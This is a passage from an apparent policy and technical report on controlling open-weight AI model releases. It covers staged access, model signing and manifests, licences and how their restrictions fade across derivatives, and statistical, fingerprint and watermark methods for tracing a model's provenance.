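A developer could split the model, publishing most of its layers and keeping the rest on a server. For each token, the user's machine would do part of the calculation, send the intermediate numbers to the server and wait for the reply. GLM-5.3's model card lists a speed of 115 tokens a second when the model runs as a service, or 8.7 milliseconds per token. Adding a network round trip of 50 milliseconds to each token would cut that to 17 tokens a second. A user could also record what goes to the server and what comes back, then train replacement layers on those examples. To make this prohibitively expensive, the developer would need to keep enough layers on the server, and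 finding out how many would be expensive for a very large model.

A developer can tie a model to particular hardware by encrypting the file and giving the key only to approved processors, which decrypt the weights in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. The developer can refuse a key to a known abuser, and could require keys to be renewed regularly. But GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up 753 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Holding them would require at least ten 80-gigabyte processors, and the protection would have to cover every processor and the links between them. An attacker who broke into one such machine could extract an unencrypted copy that runs anywhere.

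Homomorphic encryption also allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The user would never see the weights, but the answers would be encrypted too, so the key holder would have to decrypt each one. The calculations are also far slower. If they took 1,000 times as long, GLM-5.3 would produce one token about every nine seconds. Özcan and colleagues mention a simpler scheme, Deep-Lock, which keeps the weights encrypted until an authorised user supplies a key. This protects a stolen file, but an authorised user can copy the weights once they are decrypted in ordinary memory.

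Tse and colleagues consider encryption and hardware-held keys promising in concept, but nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model. Splitting the model or using homomorphic encryption would also rule out offline use. For now, hosted fine-tuning is the only middle option that works for full-size models.

### Whether stages are worth the trouble

Staged access ends in an irreversible release unless the developer is prepared to stop. Z.ai announced the length of its delay on the first day, which suggests that it expected to publish whatever the partners found. A delay still helps if people use it to patch software or strengthen the model. If the model has an ability that defenders cannot counter, a delay does not help, and the developer has to keep the weights closed.

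Vetting also favours organisations that the developer already knows. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made this complaint about Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Yet the collaborators named in Z.ai's own tests were universities and security firms. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register for their most capable hacking models, which is awkward for a volunteer who maintains old software alone. Such volunteers matter here because the flaws that GLM-5.3 found had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years. A developer could offer early access to the maintainers of any project in which its model finds a serious flaw. For GLM-5.3 that would have meant at most 269 projects, which seems manageable.

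The hardest objection to answer is that competitors need not wait. CAISI found that Kimi K3, launched in July, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June, and GLM-5.3 overtook K3 in August. AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months is a rough guide to how long a leading closed developer can keep an ability from the public by withholding a model's weights. An open-weight developer whose rivals are a month behind has much less time.

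A delay before releasing a model's weights may still be long enough to be useful. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the makers 90 days to fix them. Had Z.ai waited 90 days from launch, it would have published GLM-5.3's weights on 12 November, 11 weeks later than it did. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights shortly before that date, but it had cut hacking data from the model. So the longer wait might well have kept the most capable open-weight hacking model out of circulation while software makers worked through the flaws it had found. Z.ai would have borne the commercial cost of the delay alone, and a company will more readily accept such a delay if its competitors have to accept it too.

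## Signatures, manifests and licences that travel with a copy

Nine days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Hugging Face listed 40 modified versions of the model. Anyone who downloads one of them needs to know which model it came from, who changed it and what they are allowed to do with it. Honest publishers can answer these questions by attaching records to the files. (Working out the origin of a copy with no records, or false ones, means comparing the models themselves.)

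### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, in a pattern nobody can predict without redoing the calculation. Finding two different files with the same hash by trial and error would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

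A downloader who gets the same hash as the publisher has the same file. Comparing hashes catches damaged downloads but is weaker against an attacker. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that a stored hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since somebody stored it. They may have been the wrong bytes to begin with. An attacker who can replace the file on a web page can usually replace the hash next to it as well.

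### Signatures

A digital signature links a hash to whoever vouches for it. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. A signing program computes the signature from the private key and the hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key should be able to make one.

A large model consists of many files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed a way to sign them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The publisher's program lists every file with its hash, signs this list (the manifest), and stores the signature in a separate file. The downloader's program checks the signature, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifest. Because one signature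 covers the whole list, an attacker can't combine the weights from one signed release with the settings from another. The check fails if the downloader has added, removed or edited any file that the manifest covers.

Publishers sometimes lose private keys, and thieves steal them. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The guide to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program that implements the OpenSSF format, describes how this works. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the account to a new key. The program signs the manifest, discards the key and records the signing in a public log that only accepts additions. A downloader names the account that should have signed and checks that it did. Publishers who remember to check the log can find signatures they didn't make.

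Until November 2026 this arrangement had a serious flaw, which Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains. One of the signature methods that Sigstore accepts, Ed25519, tests whether

S·B = R + k·A

where R and S make up the signature, A is the public key, B is a fixed point on a curve, and k is a number that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted a public key A that behaves like zero. With that key, k·A is zero for every message, so a single pair of R and S passes the test for any file at all. An attacker who briefly stole someone's login token could get a ten-minute certificate for this key and a timestamp for the signature. The same signature and timestamp would then fit new files indefinitely, all in the victim's name. Chainguard, a software security company, reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it the same day. The model-signing program relies on Sigstore's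 Python library, one of those they fixed, so anyone who verifies models with an older copy should update it.

A valid signature means that someone in control of the right key or account published exactly these files. That person may not have trained the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses Llama 3.1, which Meta trained and NVIDIA signed, as an example from the company's signed catalogue.

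Signatures also can't stop an attacker who gets inside the publisher's own systems. In December 2024, attackers did this to Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package. The first malicious versions came out of the project's normal release process with valid attestations, which are signed statements about a file's origin. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those versions had no attestations. Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that investigators used this difference to tell the two batches apart, which helped with the clean-up.

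A few large publishers have adopted model signing. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that Google's model site Kaggle is adopting it. Downloaders also have to check the signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's NIM software compares checksums automatically, but users must check the signature separately. As long as unsigned models are common, an attacker can leave out the signature and few people will be suspicious.

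### Bills of materials and model cards

A bill of materials lists what a product contains. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), three formats dominate for software: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation; CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP; and SWID Tags, which NIST maintains. SPDX and CycloneDX are formal international standards, and both now have fields for AI. A model's bill of materials can list its datasets, base model, licence and known limitations in a form that software can read.

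In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) set up a group of servers that would load a model only if the operator had signed it and a signed bill of materials gave its licence as Apache 2.0 or MIT. The servers refused a correctly signed model because its bill declared version 3 of the GPL. With the signature check alone, they would have loaded it. However, the signature on a bill of materials only identifies who made the claims in it, and those claims may still be false.

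*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption of AI bills of materials as limited, because few people know about them, the tools are immature and somebody has to keep each bill up to date. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of the information for a bill publishers provide. They generated a bill from the public page of each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, and the bills scored an average of 54 out of 100.

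That average makes the documentation look better than it is. The lowest score was 46.6, because every bill earned points for fields that the tool can fill in itself, such as the name of the format. The individual fields are more informative. About 73% of the bills had a licence, 39% named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% assessed safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 had one that went beyond placeholder text. (The tool found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 bills, which probably reflects a fault in the tool.)

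Most of this information comes from the model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model. On Hugging Face, a card can start with structured fields, including `base_model`, which names the model's parent. A related tag can add whether the maker fine-tuned, quantized or merged the parent. The `base_model` field identifies the parent's page but not the exact version, so the link becomes ambiguous if the parent's files change. The field is also optional. To map the parents of 2.1 million models for *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) also had to search the text of the cards and look for clues in the models' names.

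### A worked example with three parties

Suppose a laboratory signs and publishes a base model. A software firm fine-tunes it to summarise medical notes, and a hobbyist then quantizes the firm's version to run on a laptop. Each code in the table stands for a hash.

| File | Laboratory's base model | Firm's fine-tuned version | Hobbyist's quantized version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | W1 | W2 | W3 |
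| Settings | S1 | S1 | S2 |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | T1 | T1 | T1 |
| Licence | L1 | L1 | L1 |
| Model card | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| Manifest | M1 | M2 | M3 |

The hash of the weights changes at both steps. W2 would look nothing like W1 even if the firm had adjusted only one weight in a billion, so comparing hashes can't show that two models are related. The tokenizer's hash stays the same, but that is weak evidence because anyone can copy a tokenizer. If the hobbyist used GGUF, a popular format that packs the weights, settings and tokenizer into one file, there would be no separate tokenizer hash to compare. The laboratory's signature correctly fails to match either derivative, since the laboratory had no part in making them.

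The parties therefore have to state the links between the models and sign those statements:

- The laboratory signs M1.
- The firm signs M2, together with a statement that it made this model by fine-tuning the one with manifest M1. The statement should also describe the training data and give the licence.
- The hobbyist signs M3, together with a statement that it comes from M2. This one should name the quantization program, its version and its settings.

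The firm and the hobbyist should also pass on the earlier manifests and signatures. The OpenSSF format reserves a place for extra information, but Maruseac and colleagues wrote that it was not yet supported. For now, the statements fit better in a signed bill of materials.

Someone who downloads the hobbyist's version can then work backwards.

1. Check the hobbyist's signature and recompute the hashes. If they match, these are the files that the hobbyist published.
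2. Check the firm's signature on M2 and the laboratory's on M1. The downloader needs only the manifests for this, which are tiny compared with the weights. If the signatures are valid, both parent models are genuine releases from the named publishers.
3. Repeat the quantization. With the same program and settings, the firm's weights should normally produce a file whose hash is W3. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is about two minutes' download at a gigabit per second. For Kimi K3.1 Pro's 5.6 terabytes it would be about 12 and a half hours. Only one trustworthy person has to do this and publish the result.
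4. Take the firm's word for the fine-tuning. To repeat it, the downloader would need the firm's data, code and random choices, and medical notes are usually confidential. Even with all of these, different processors can round numbers slightly differently, which is enough to change the hash.

The downloader can therefore verify every step except the one where someone could have trained new behaviour into the model. The firm might have started from a different model or added a hidden behaviour. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains give more people the chance to do this and make it harder to establish who is responsible.

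### Proof of training

A proof of training could let others verify how the firm trained a model without relying on its word. The firm would first publish commitments, which are codes that bind it to particular data and starting weights without revealing them. After training, it would produce a zero-knowledge proof that applying the stated procedure to that data and those weights gives the finished model. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the medical notes.

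Proving every step of training is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an old and small image classifier. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days to prove. No existing method comes close to proving the pretraining of a large language model.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the firm uses LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced the first proof system for it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step, depending on the size of the addition. For 10,000 steps, that is about two days or three and a half days. A laptop can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. A firm with a strong reason to prove its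 fine-tuning might find this practical, although a larger model would take longer.

To avoid the computation needed to prove each step, Liang and colleagues have the developer prove a finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't train the model on them. The main calculations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model. It could be valuable for closed models, but it adds little for an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights and run the test.

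Even a full proof of training would show only that the firm used the data it had committed to, and it would still be valid if that data contained something harmful. *AIBoMGen* proposes an approach that needs less computation, in which the computing platform that trains the model records the data, settings and resulting hashes, then signs the record. Downloaders then have to trust the platform instead of the firm, which seems reasonable when the platform is independent of the firm.

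### Licences

A model's licence states what other people may do with it, and the developer usually intends it to cover every later copy.

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use and mainly require people to keep the licence and copyright notices. They were written for software, which leaves some doubt about how they apply to weights and documentation. The Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 to cover everything in a model release under one permissive licence, and version 1.1 followed in May 2026. By the end of August, 12 publishers had used OpenMDW for 48 groups of releases (OpenMDW, 2026). NVIDIA published 30 of these, so adoption elsewhere is still modest.

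Licences with use restrictions let people use, change and share a model for any purpose except those the licence lists. The best-known family is RAIL ("responsible AI licence"), whose OpenRAIL versions require anyone who makes a derivative model to pass the restrictions on. Some companies write their own terms instead. Meta's Llama licence has rules on acceptable use, and Z.ai reportedly requires the largest companies to pass a security review before they offer GLM-5.3 as a service.

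Finding out which licence applies to a model can be hard. OpenMDW found that the metadata for OpenSeek-Small-v1 had at times listed a different licence from the file in its repository. Accounts of GLM-5.3's licence also conflict. In such cases, a program that reads only the metadata, as Mikhalev's servers read only the bill of materials, will make the wrong decision.

### How restrictions get lost

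A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities automatically, but a restriction stays visible only if the derivative's maker restates it. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens, using the metadata, model cards and licence files of all 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They identified 1,033,781 links between parents and derivatives, then used a program to search the licence texts for restrictions on use. On 200 texts that a person and a language model had also labelled, 96% of the restrictions the program reported were real, and it found 91% of those present.

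The researchers started from the 1,916 models that had restrictions and no parent of their own, and followed their descendants for up to ten generations. These numbered 133,812. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 generations:

share remaining after h generations ≈ 2^(−h/1.31)

That gives about 59% after one generation, 35% after two and 20% after three.

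Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public records were good enough to settle whether a restriction applied. A model failed this test if licence information was missing for it or any of its ancestors, or if it came from a merge of models with conflicting terms. In the first generation, 38% of models passed. The share rose to around half in the next few generations, then fell to 26% in the sixth and 9% in the seventh. The researchers call the seventh generation the "governance horizon" because it is the first in which at most 20% of models pass. I would put more weight on the 38%, since it shows that most models already fail in the first generation.

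Some of the loss may be measurement error. The program that traced parents was accurate overall, but it assigned a parent to 31% of the sampled models that GPT-5 judged to have none. An unrelated model wrongly counted as a descendant would usually look like one that had dropped its restrictions. A missing restriction also doesn't prove a breach. Xu and colleagues stress that the original terms may still bind the maker of a derivative whose page doesn't mention them.

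Merging models can also remove licence restrictions. When every parent with a known licence had restrictions, 4.5% of merged models appeared under a permissive licence, compared with 6.6% when the parents' terms conflicted. The difference is small, and the researchers could not fully rule out that the age of the models explains it.

For comparison, the team looked at Python software packages, which list the other packages they depend on in machine-readable form. Starting from packages under the GPL, an index of how restrictive the licences were fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42. This suggests that machine-readable links help, but the comparison is loose because the index measures something different from the share of models with a visible restriction, and a package that depends on another doesn't contain an altered copy of it.

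Xu and colleagues also simulated remedies. A rule that gave unlicensed derivatives their parent's licence barely moved the horizon when applied to half of them, because many had no ancestor with a licence to copy. Requiring each model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, extended the horizon from 7 generations to an average of 8.5 at the same level of enforcement, and to almost 20 at three-quarters. Part of that gain comes from the default, which imposes restrictions that a model's maker may never have intended.

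### The dispute over use restrictions

The open-source movement objects to use restrictions on principle. In Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the organisation defends the freedom to use, study, modify and share software without asking the rights holder for permission. Its long-standing definition of open source excludes any licence that bars particular fields of use. (Its main complaint about open-weight models in that article is a different one, that developers withhold the training data and code.)

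This objection has a practical side, because licence restrictions make work for the people who read and try to follow them. The restrictions Xu and colleagues searched for included military use, surveillance and malware, but also medical, legal and financial uses. The firm in the worked example, which summarises medical notes, might need a lawyer to find out whether it could use a model whose licence restricts medical uses. Someone who merges three models may have to reconcile three sets of terms.

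Supporters can reply that a restriction gives the developer grounds to act against a company that ignores it, and gives a hosting platform a reason to remove a derivative. It also tells honest users what the developer considers unacceptable. For any of this to work, somebody has to notice the breach, identify who committed it and be willing to go to court. The developer can't see private use, and the alleged military use of Meta's models in China shows how little effect a licence can have across borders.

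A licence is normally enforceable because copying without permission infringes copyright, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which a training program produces automatically. If it doesn't, the licence may bind people only as a contract. Someone who gets the file from a third party without accepting the terms could then argue that they aren't bound by them.

The usefulness of a licence restriction probably depends on whom it targets. Z.ai's reported condition for GLM-5.3 applies only to very large companies, which are few, operate in public, and have legal departments that would rather avoid a dispute. A ban on writing malware is probably less useful, because it targets anonymous people who are already willing to break the criminal law.

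## Identifying unlabelled copies and derivatives

People who ignore a model's licence can also leave the model card blank or write a false one, and honest publishers often don't name the parent model. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origin. Identifying such a model requires comparing it with the models it might have come from, which researchers call heritage inference.

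An investigator who has the suspect model's weights can compare them directly with another model's, and the result can be close to conclusive. If the model is available only through an app or a paid service, the investigator has to rely on its answers, which are weaker evidence. The original developer can help in both situations by planting a signal in the model before release.

### Rebuilding family trees from weights

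Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only a little, so a derivative stays close to its parent. For two models u and v with the same architecture, Horwitz and colleagues measure the distance as

d(u, v) = (1/L) · Σ ‖u_l − v_l‖

where L is the number of layers, u_l and v_l are the weights in layer l, and the double bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences. In a family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent-to-child steps between each pair.

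Models fine-tuned with LoRA need a different measure. LoRA adds weights to a layer, and the rank of those weights is the number of independent patterns they can contain. If two people fine-tune the same base model with additions of rank 8 and 16, their versions differ from the base by at most 8 and 16 patterns, but from each other by up to 24. Counting patterns therefore shows that the base is the closest relative of both. In one test, this count gave 100% accuracy, while the ordinary distance gave 78%.

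Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are:

k = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

Here w is a weight and μ is the average weight in its layer. Extreme weights became more common during broad training and less common during specialised fine-tuning, so a base model usually has higher kurtosis than its fine-tuned version and can be identified as the parent. An algorithm then looks for the tree that connects all the models with the least total distance, adding a penalty for any link that seems to run from child to parent.

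The researchers tested the method on more than 500 models, nearly all for recognising images. When every model had gone through full fine-tuning, the method recovered 94% of the links with the right direction. In a mixed collection, which is closer to a real repository, it recovered 90% within each family. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4%, and quantizing half of the models lowered it by less than 1%. The method also reconstructed the history of five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with one mistake, identifying version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3 instead of a sibling.

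The method assumes that each model has one parent, so it doesn't yet handle merges. It also requires information on whether each model went through broad or specialised training. Comparing every pair among two million models would take two trillion comparisons. Sorting the models by architecture first would remove most of these, but Casper and colleagues still consider continuous monitoring of a whole platform infeasible with current methods.

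### Testing whether two models were trained independently

A small distance between two models is suspicious only if unrelated models are rarely that close. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two sets of weights are independent, which holds if each model began training from its own randomly drawn weights. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

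The test relies on the fact that each layer contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary. Two separately trained models have no reason to put similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's order. The test has three steps:

1. Pair each unit in one model with a unit in the same layer of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall.
2. Calculate how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is how many positions apart the two units in pair i are.
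3. Convert r into a p-value for each layer, and combine the layers.

If every unit pairs with the one in its own position, r is 1. For unrelated models, every order is equally likely, so r averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(h − 1). Llama 2 7B has h = 11,008 of these units in each layer, so r would rarely exceed 0.03 by chance.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 7B and its derivatives, the p-values were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). One derivative, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The p-values are valid whatever data the models learned from, which matters because shared training data is the obvious innocent explanation when two models look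 alike.

A dishonest publisher can defeat this version of the test by rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version, which pairs the units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that must be rearranged in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. It kept working when the researchers retrained individual blocks of a derivative from scratch. It can also compare models with different architectures and locate the parts they share. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

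The second version doesn't give exact p-values, although its results for 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as p-values should be. In a separate check, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting points and compared them at four stages. One of the four results was 0.027, which would count as a match at the 5% threshold common in science. True derivatives scored so much lower that investigators can use a far stricter threshold and miss very few of them.

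Neither version of the test shows which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. Both versions also fail to detect distillation, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights and the test correctly treats it as independent.

### When only the answers are visible

The similarity of two models' answers can, on its own, be a misleading guide to whether one was derived from the other. Zhu and colleagues found that the text predictions of CodeLlama, Meta's programming version of Llama 2, were less similar to Llama 2's than those of the first Llama, which was trained separately. Fine-tuning can move a model's predictions away from its parent's, and similar training data makes the predictions of unrelated models more alike.

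*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether a suspect model derives from a possible parent. The test sends the same random prompts to both models and to a set of control models, which resemble the possible parent but have no connection with the suspect. It then measures how often the suspect's answer starts with the same token as the possible parent's, and how often it starts with the same token as each control's. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. The test reports a derivative only if it can reject all of these hypotheses, with a combined error rate of 5%.

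Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 50% of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 45%. With m as the average of the two shares and T as the number of prompts:

z = (0.50 − 0.45) / √(2m(1 − m)/T) = 0.05 / 0.0129 ≈ 3.9

A z-score this high would arise by chance about once in 19,000 tries. With 300 prompts, the same percentages would give a z-score of 1.2, which is too low to support a conclusion.

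On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the test's reported matches were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true derivatives. Extra prompts helped it find more derivatives but made its matches less reliable, because it began to detect slight similarities unrelated to descent. The 5% error rate therefore applies to the claim that two models are unusually similar, not to the inference that they are related by descent, and adding prompts can't fix this limitation.

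The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls chosen at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of reported matches were correct. If all the controls are general models, any two medical models will look unusually similar. But when the investigators had a particular parent in mind from the start, nearly all matches were correct.

### Using the order of the training data

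A developer that kept a record of its training run can use a more exact test. Language models retain more traces of text from late in training than of text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run. The statistic is the rank correlation between each example's position in the training order and the probability that the suspect assigns to it. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model can show this correlation only by chance, even if it was trained on the same documents.

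The correlation is small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Reaching a p-value of 10⁻⁸ takes roughly (5.6/ρ)² examples, where ρ is the correlation. That is about 3,100 examples for a correlation of 0.1 and about 314,000 for 0.01. Adjusting for the predictions of an unrelated reference model reduces the number needed about tenfold.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and got p-values of around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had hidden their origin but also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent labelling mistake. According to its documentation, one widely used Pythia model was trained on data with duplicates removed, but the test matched it to the version with duplicates, with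 a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

The obstacle is that outsiders rarely know the order in which a model saw its training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. This seems a small request to make of a developer that wants others to believe its accusations of copying.

Identifying a model only from text it has already produced, without being able to query it, is much harder. One method looks for phrases that the text shares with different stages of the training data. Its median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text and reached 0.025 only with 1.28 million. Another method retrains the last part of the model several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text fits the original better than the retrained versions. It needed only 320 tokens in experiments with tiny models, but it lost its power after moderate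 fine-tuning, and few developers would repeat even 1% of a large training run to investigate a social media account.

All these tests work best when no one is trying to disguise the model. Nikolić and colleagues do not consider deliberate evasion, and neither does *Stemma* (2026), a more recent test that allows for ordinary changes to a model and to how a company serves it. A company that offers its model only as a service has more ways to disguise it than someone who publishes the weights, because the company can also filter or alter the answers.

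### Planted responses

A developer can train a model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt, then try the prompt on suspected copies and derivatives. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) combines randomly chosen secret text with the instruction "FINGERPRINT" and trains the model to reply with a fixed phrase. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is unrelated to the marked model and would produce the phrase only by chance. If that chance is one in 1,000 for each prompt, an unrelated model would produce the phrase for exactly two of ten prompts about once in 22,000 tests.

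How long these responses last depends on how the developer plants them. The method's inventors reported that their planted responses persisted through extensive fine-tuning. But *EverTracer* (2025) reports a detection rate of 0% for two Llama models after further fine-tuning. The researchers had planted those responses with LoRA, and they suggest that such responses may last less well than those planted with full fine-tuning. A developer should therefore check that its own planted responses survive fine-tuning before relying on them.

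Each check also reveals a secret prompt to whoever runs the suspect model, who can then block it. A developer therefore needs many prompts, but earlier studies of persistence planted only a few. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) examines how the number planted affects how well they persist.

Developers have to plant a signal before release, and there is little sign that they do. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language model families released in 2025 and found no mention of provenance techniques. Some developers may keep a signal secret so that nobody looks for it, but a secret signal can't deter anyone.

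### Watermarks in weights and text

Services such as Google's can watermark text by steering the random choice of each token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch that off, so the watermark for these models has to be in the weights.

A method called GaussMark adds a small secret random number to each weight in a chosen part of the model. These numbers, written ξ, are the key. To check a piece of text, the developer calculates the gradient g, the direction in which those weights would have to move to make the text more probable. Text from the marked model tends to have a gradient that points slightly towards the key. The test statistic is

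ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

where ⟨ξ, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and σ is the standard deviation of the secret numbers. Under the null hypothesis, the text has nothing to do with the key and ψ follows a standard normal distribution. It then exceeds 2.33 only 1% of the time, so a developer that uses 2.33 as its threshold will wrongly flag 1% of unrelated texts. The check requires the key and the unmarked original model, so outsiders have to rely on the developer or on someone it trusts with both.

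In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) strengthen the watermark by training the marked model further, rewarding text that scores high on ψ and penalising poor writing. On 200-token passages of news text, at a 1% false-alarm rate, detection rose from 79% to 96% for a Qwen model and from 71% to 98% for Llama 2 7B. The test still detected over 80% of passages after they were translated into French and back, but only about a quarter after heavy paraphrasing.

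A watermark also has to survive changes to the model. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) watermarked Llama 2 7B in several ways, modified it, and measured how much of its text they could still detect. The table shows their results for GaussMark and for a watermark the model learned by imitating a program that favours certain tokens. The false-alarm rate was 5%, so a detection rate near 5% means the watermark is gone.

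| Change to the model | Learned watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

In this study, fine-tuning, which is what people normally do with an open model, damaged watermarks the most. Quantization and pruning did little harm, although Casper and colleagues cite the study when they list both among the changes that can make watermarks undetectable. Training a small model on far more watermarked text, about 9 billion tokens, made its watermark last longer, but after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on general text, detection still fell to 63% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

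Later methods have improved on some of these results. Zhao and colleagues could still detect much of the text from their model after 1,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, although LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning in tests by Gloaguen and colleagues. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) introduces the first watermark designed to survive merges. Its experiments support using a merge with the unmarked original to approximate the worst case. Ordinary merges should weaken the watermark less, since people usually combine several derivatives of the same marked model.

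Watermarks can survive distillation, which gives them one clear advantage over comparing weights. When Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to imitate the predictions of a marked one, the new model's text carried most of the watermark signal. However, the two models had the same architecture, and the training used the marked model's full probabilities for each token, which a company copying a rival's model through a public service may not have.

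A watermark in a threatening letter would show which model probably wrote it, but it would be almost no help in identifying the sender, since anyone can download the model.

### Why a search produces false matches

When copies are rare, even a test with a low false-alarm rate can flag more unrelated models than copies. Suppose a platform hosts two million models, 50 of which are unlabelled copies of one company's model. A test that detects 90% of the copies and wrongly flags one in 10,000 unrelated models would flag about 45 copies and 200 unrelated models.

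true matches = 50 × 0.9 = 45

false matches = 1,999,950 × 0.0001 ≈ 200

Only 45 of the 245 flagged models, or 18%, are copies. If the platform removed every flagged model, more than four in five removals would be mistakes.

A second test changes this greatly, provided its errors have different causes from the first test's. The figures in the table are for a second test that also detects 90% of true copies.

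| Procedure | True matches | False matches | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 45 | 200 | 18% |
| Second test with unrelated errors, one false alarm in 10,000 | About 40 | 0.02 | Over 99.9% |
| Second test that repeats a tenth of the first test's false alarms | About 40 | 20 | 67% |

The drawback is that the search now misses about ten of the 50 copies instead of five. The last row shows the realistic danger when both tests compare answers, because two medical models that give similar answers in one test will probably do so in the other. Using a test of answers and then a test of weights should avoid most of this overlap.

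The same result means much more when there is already a good reason to suspect a model. In terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

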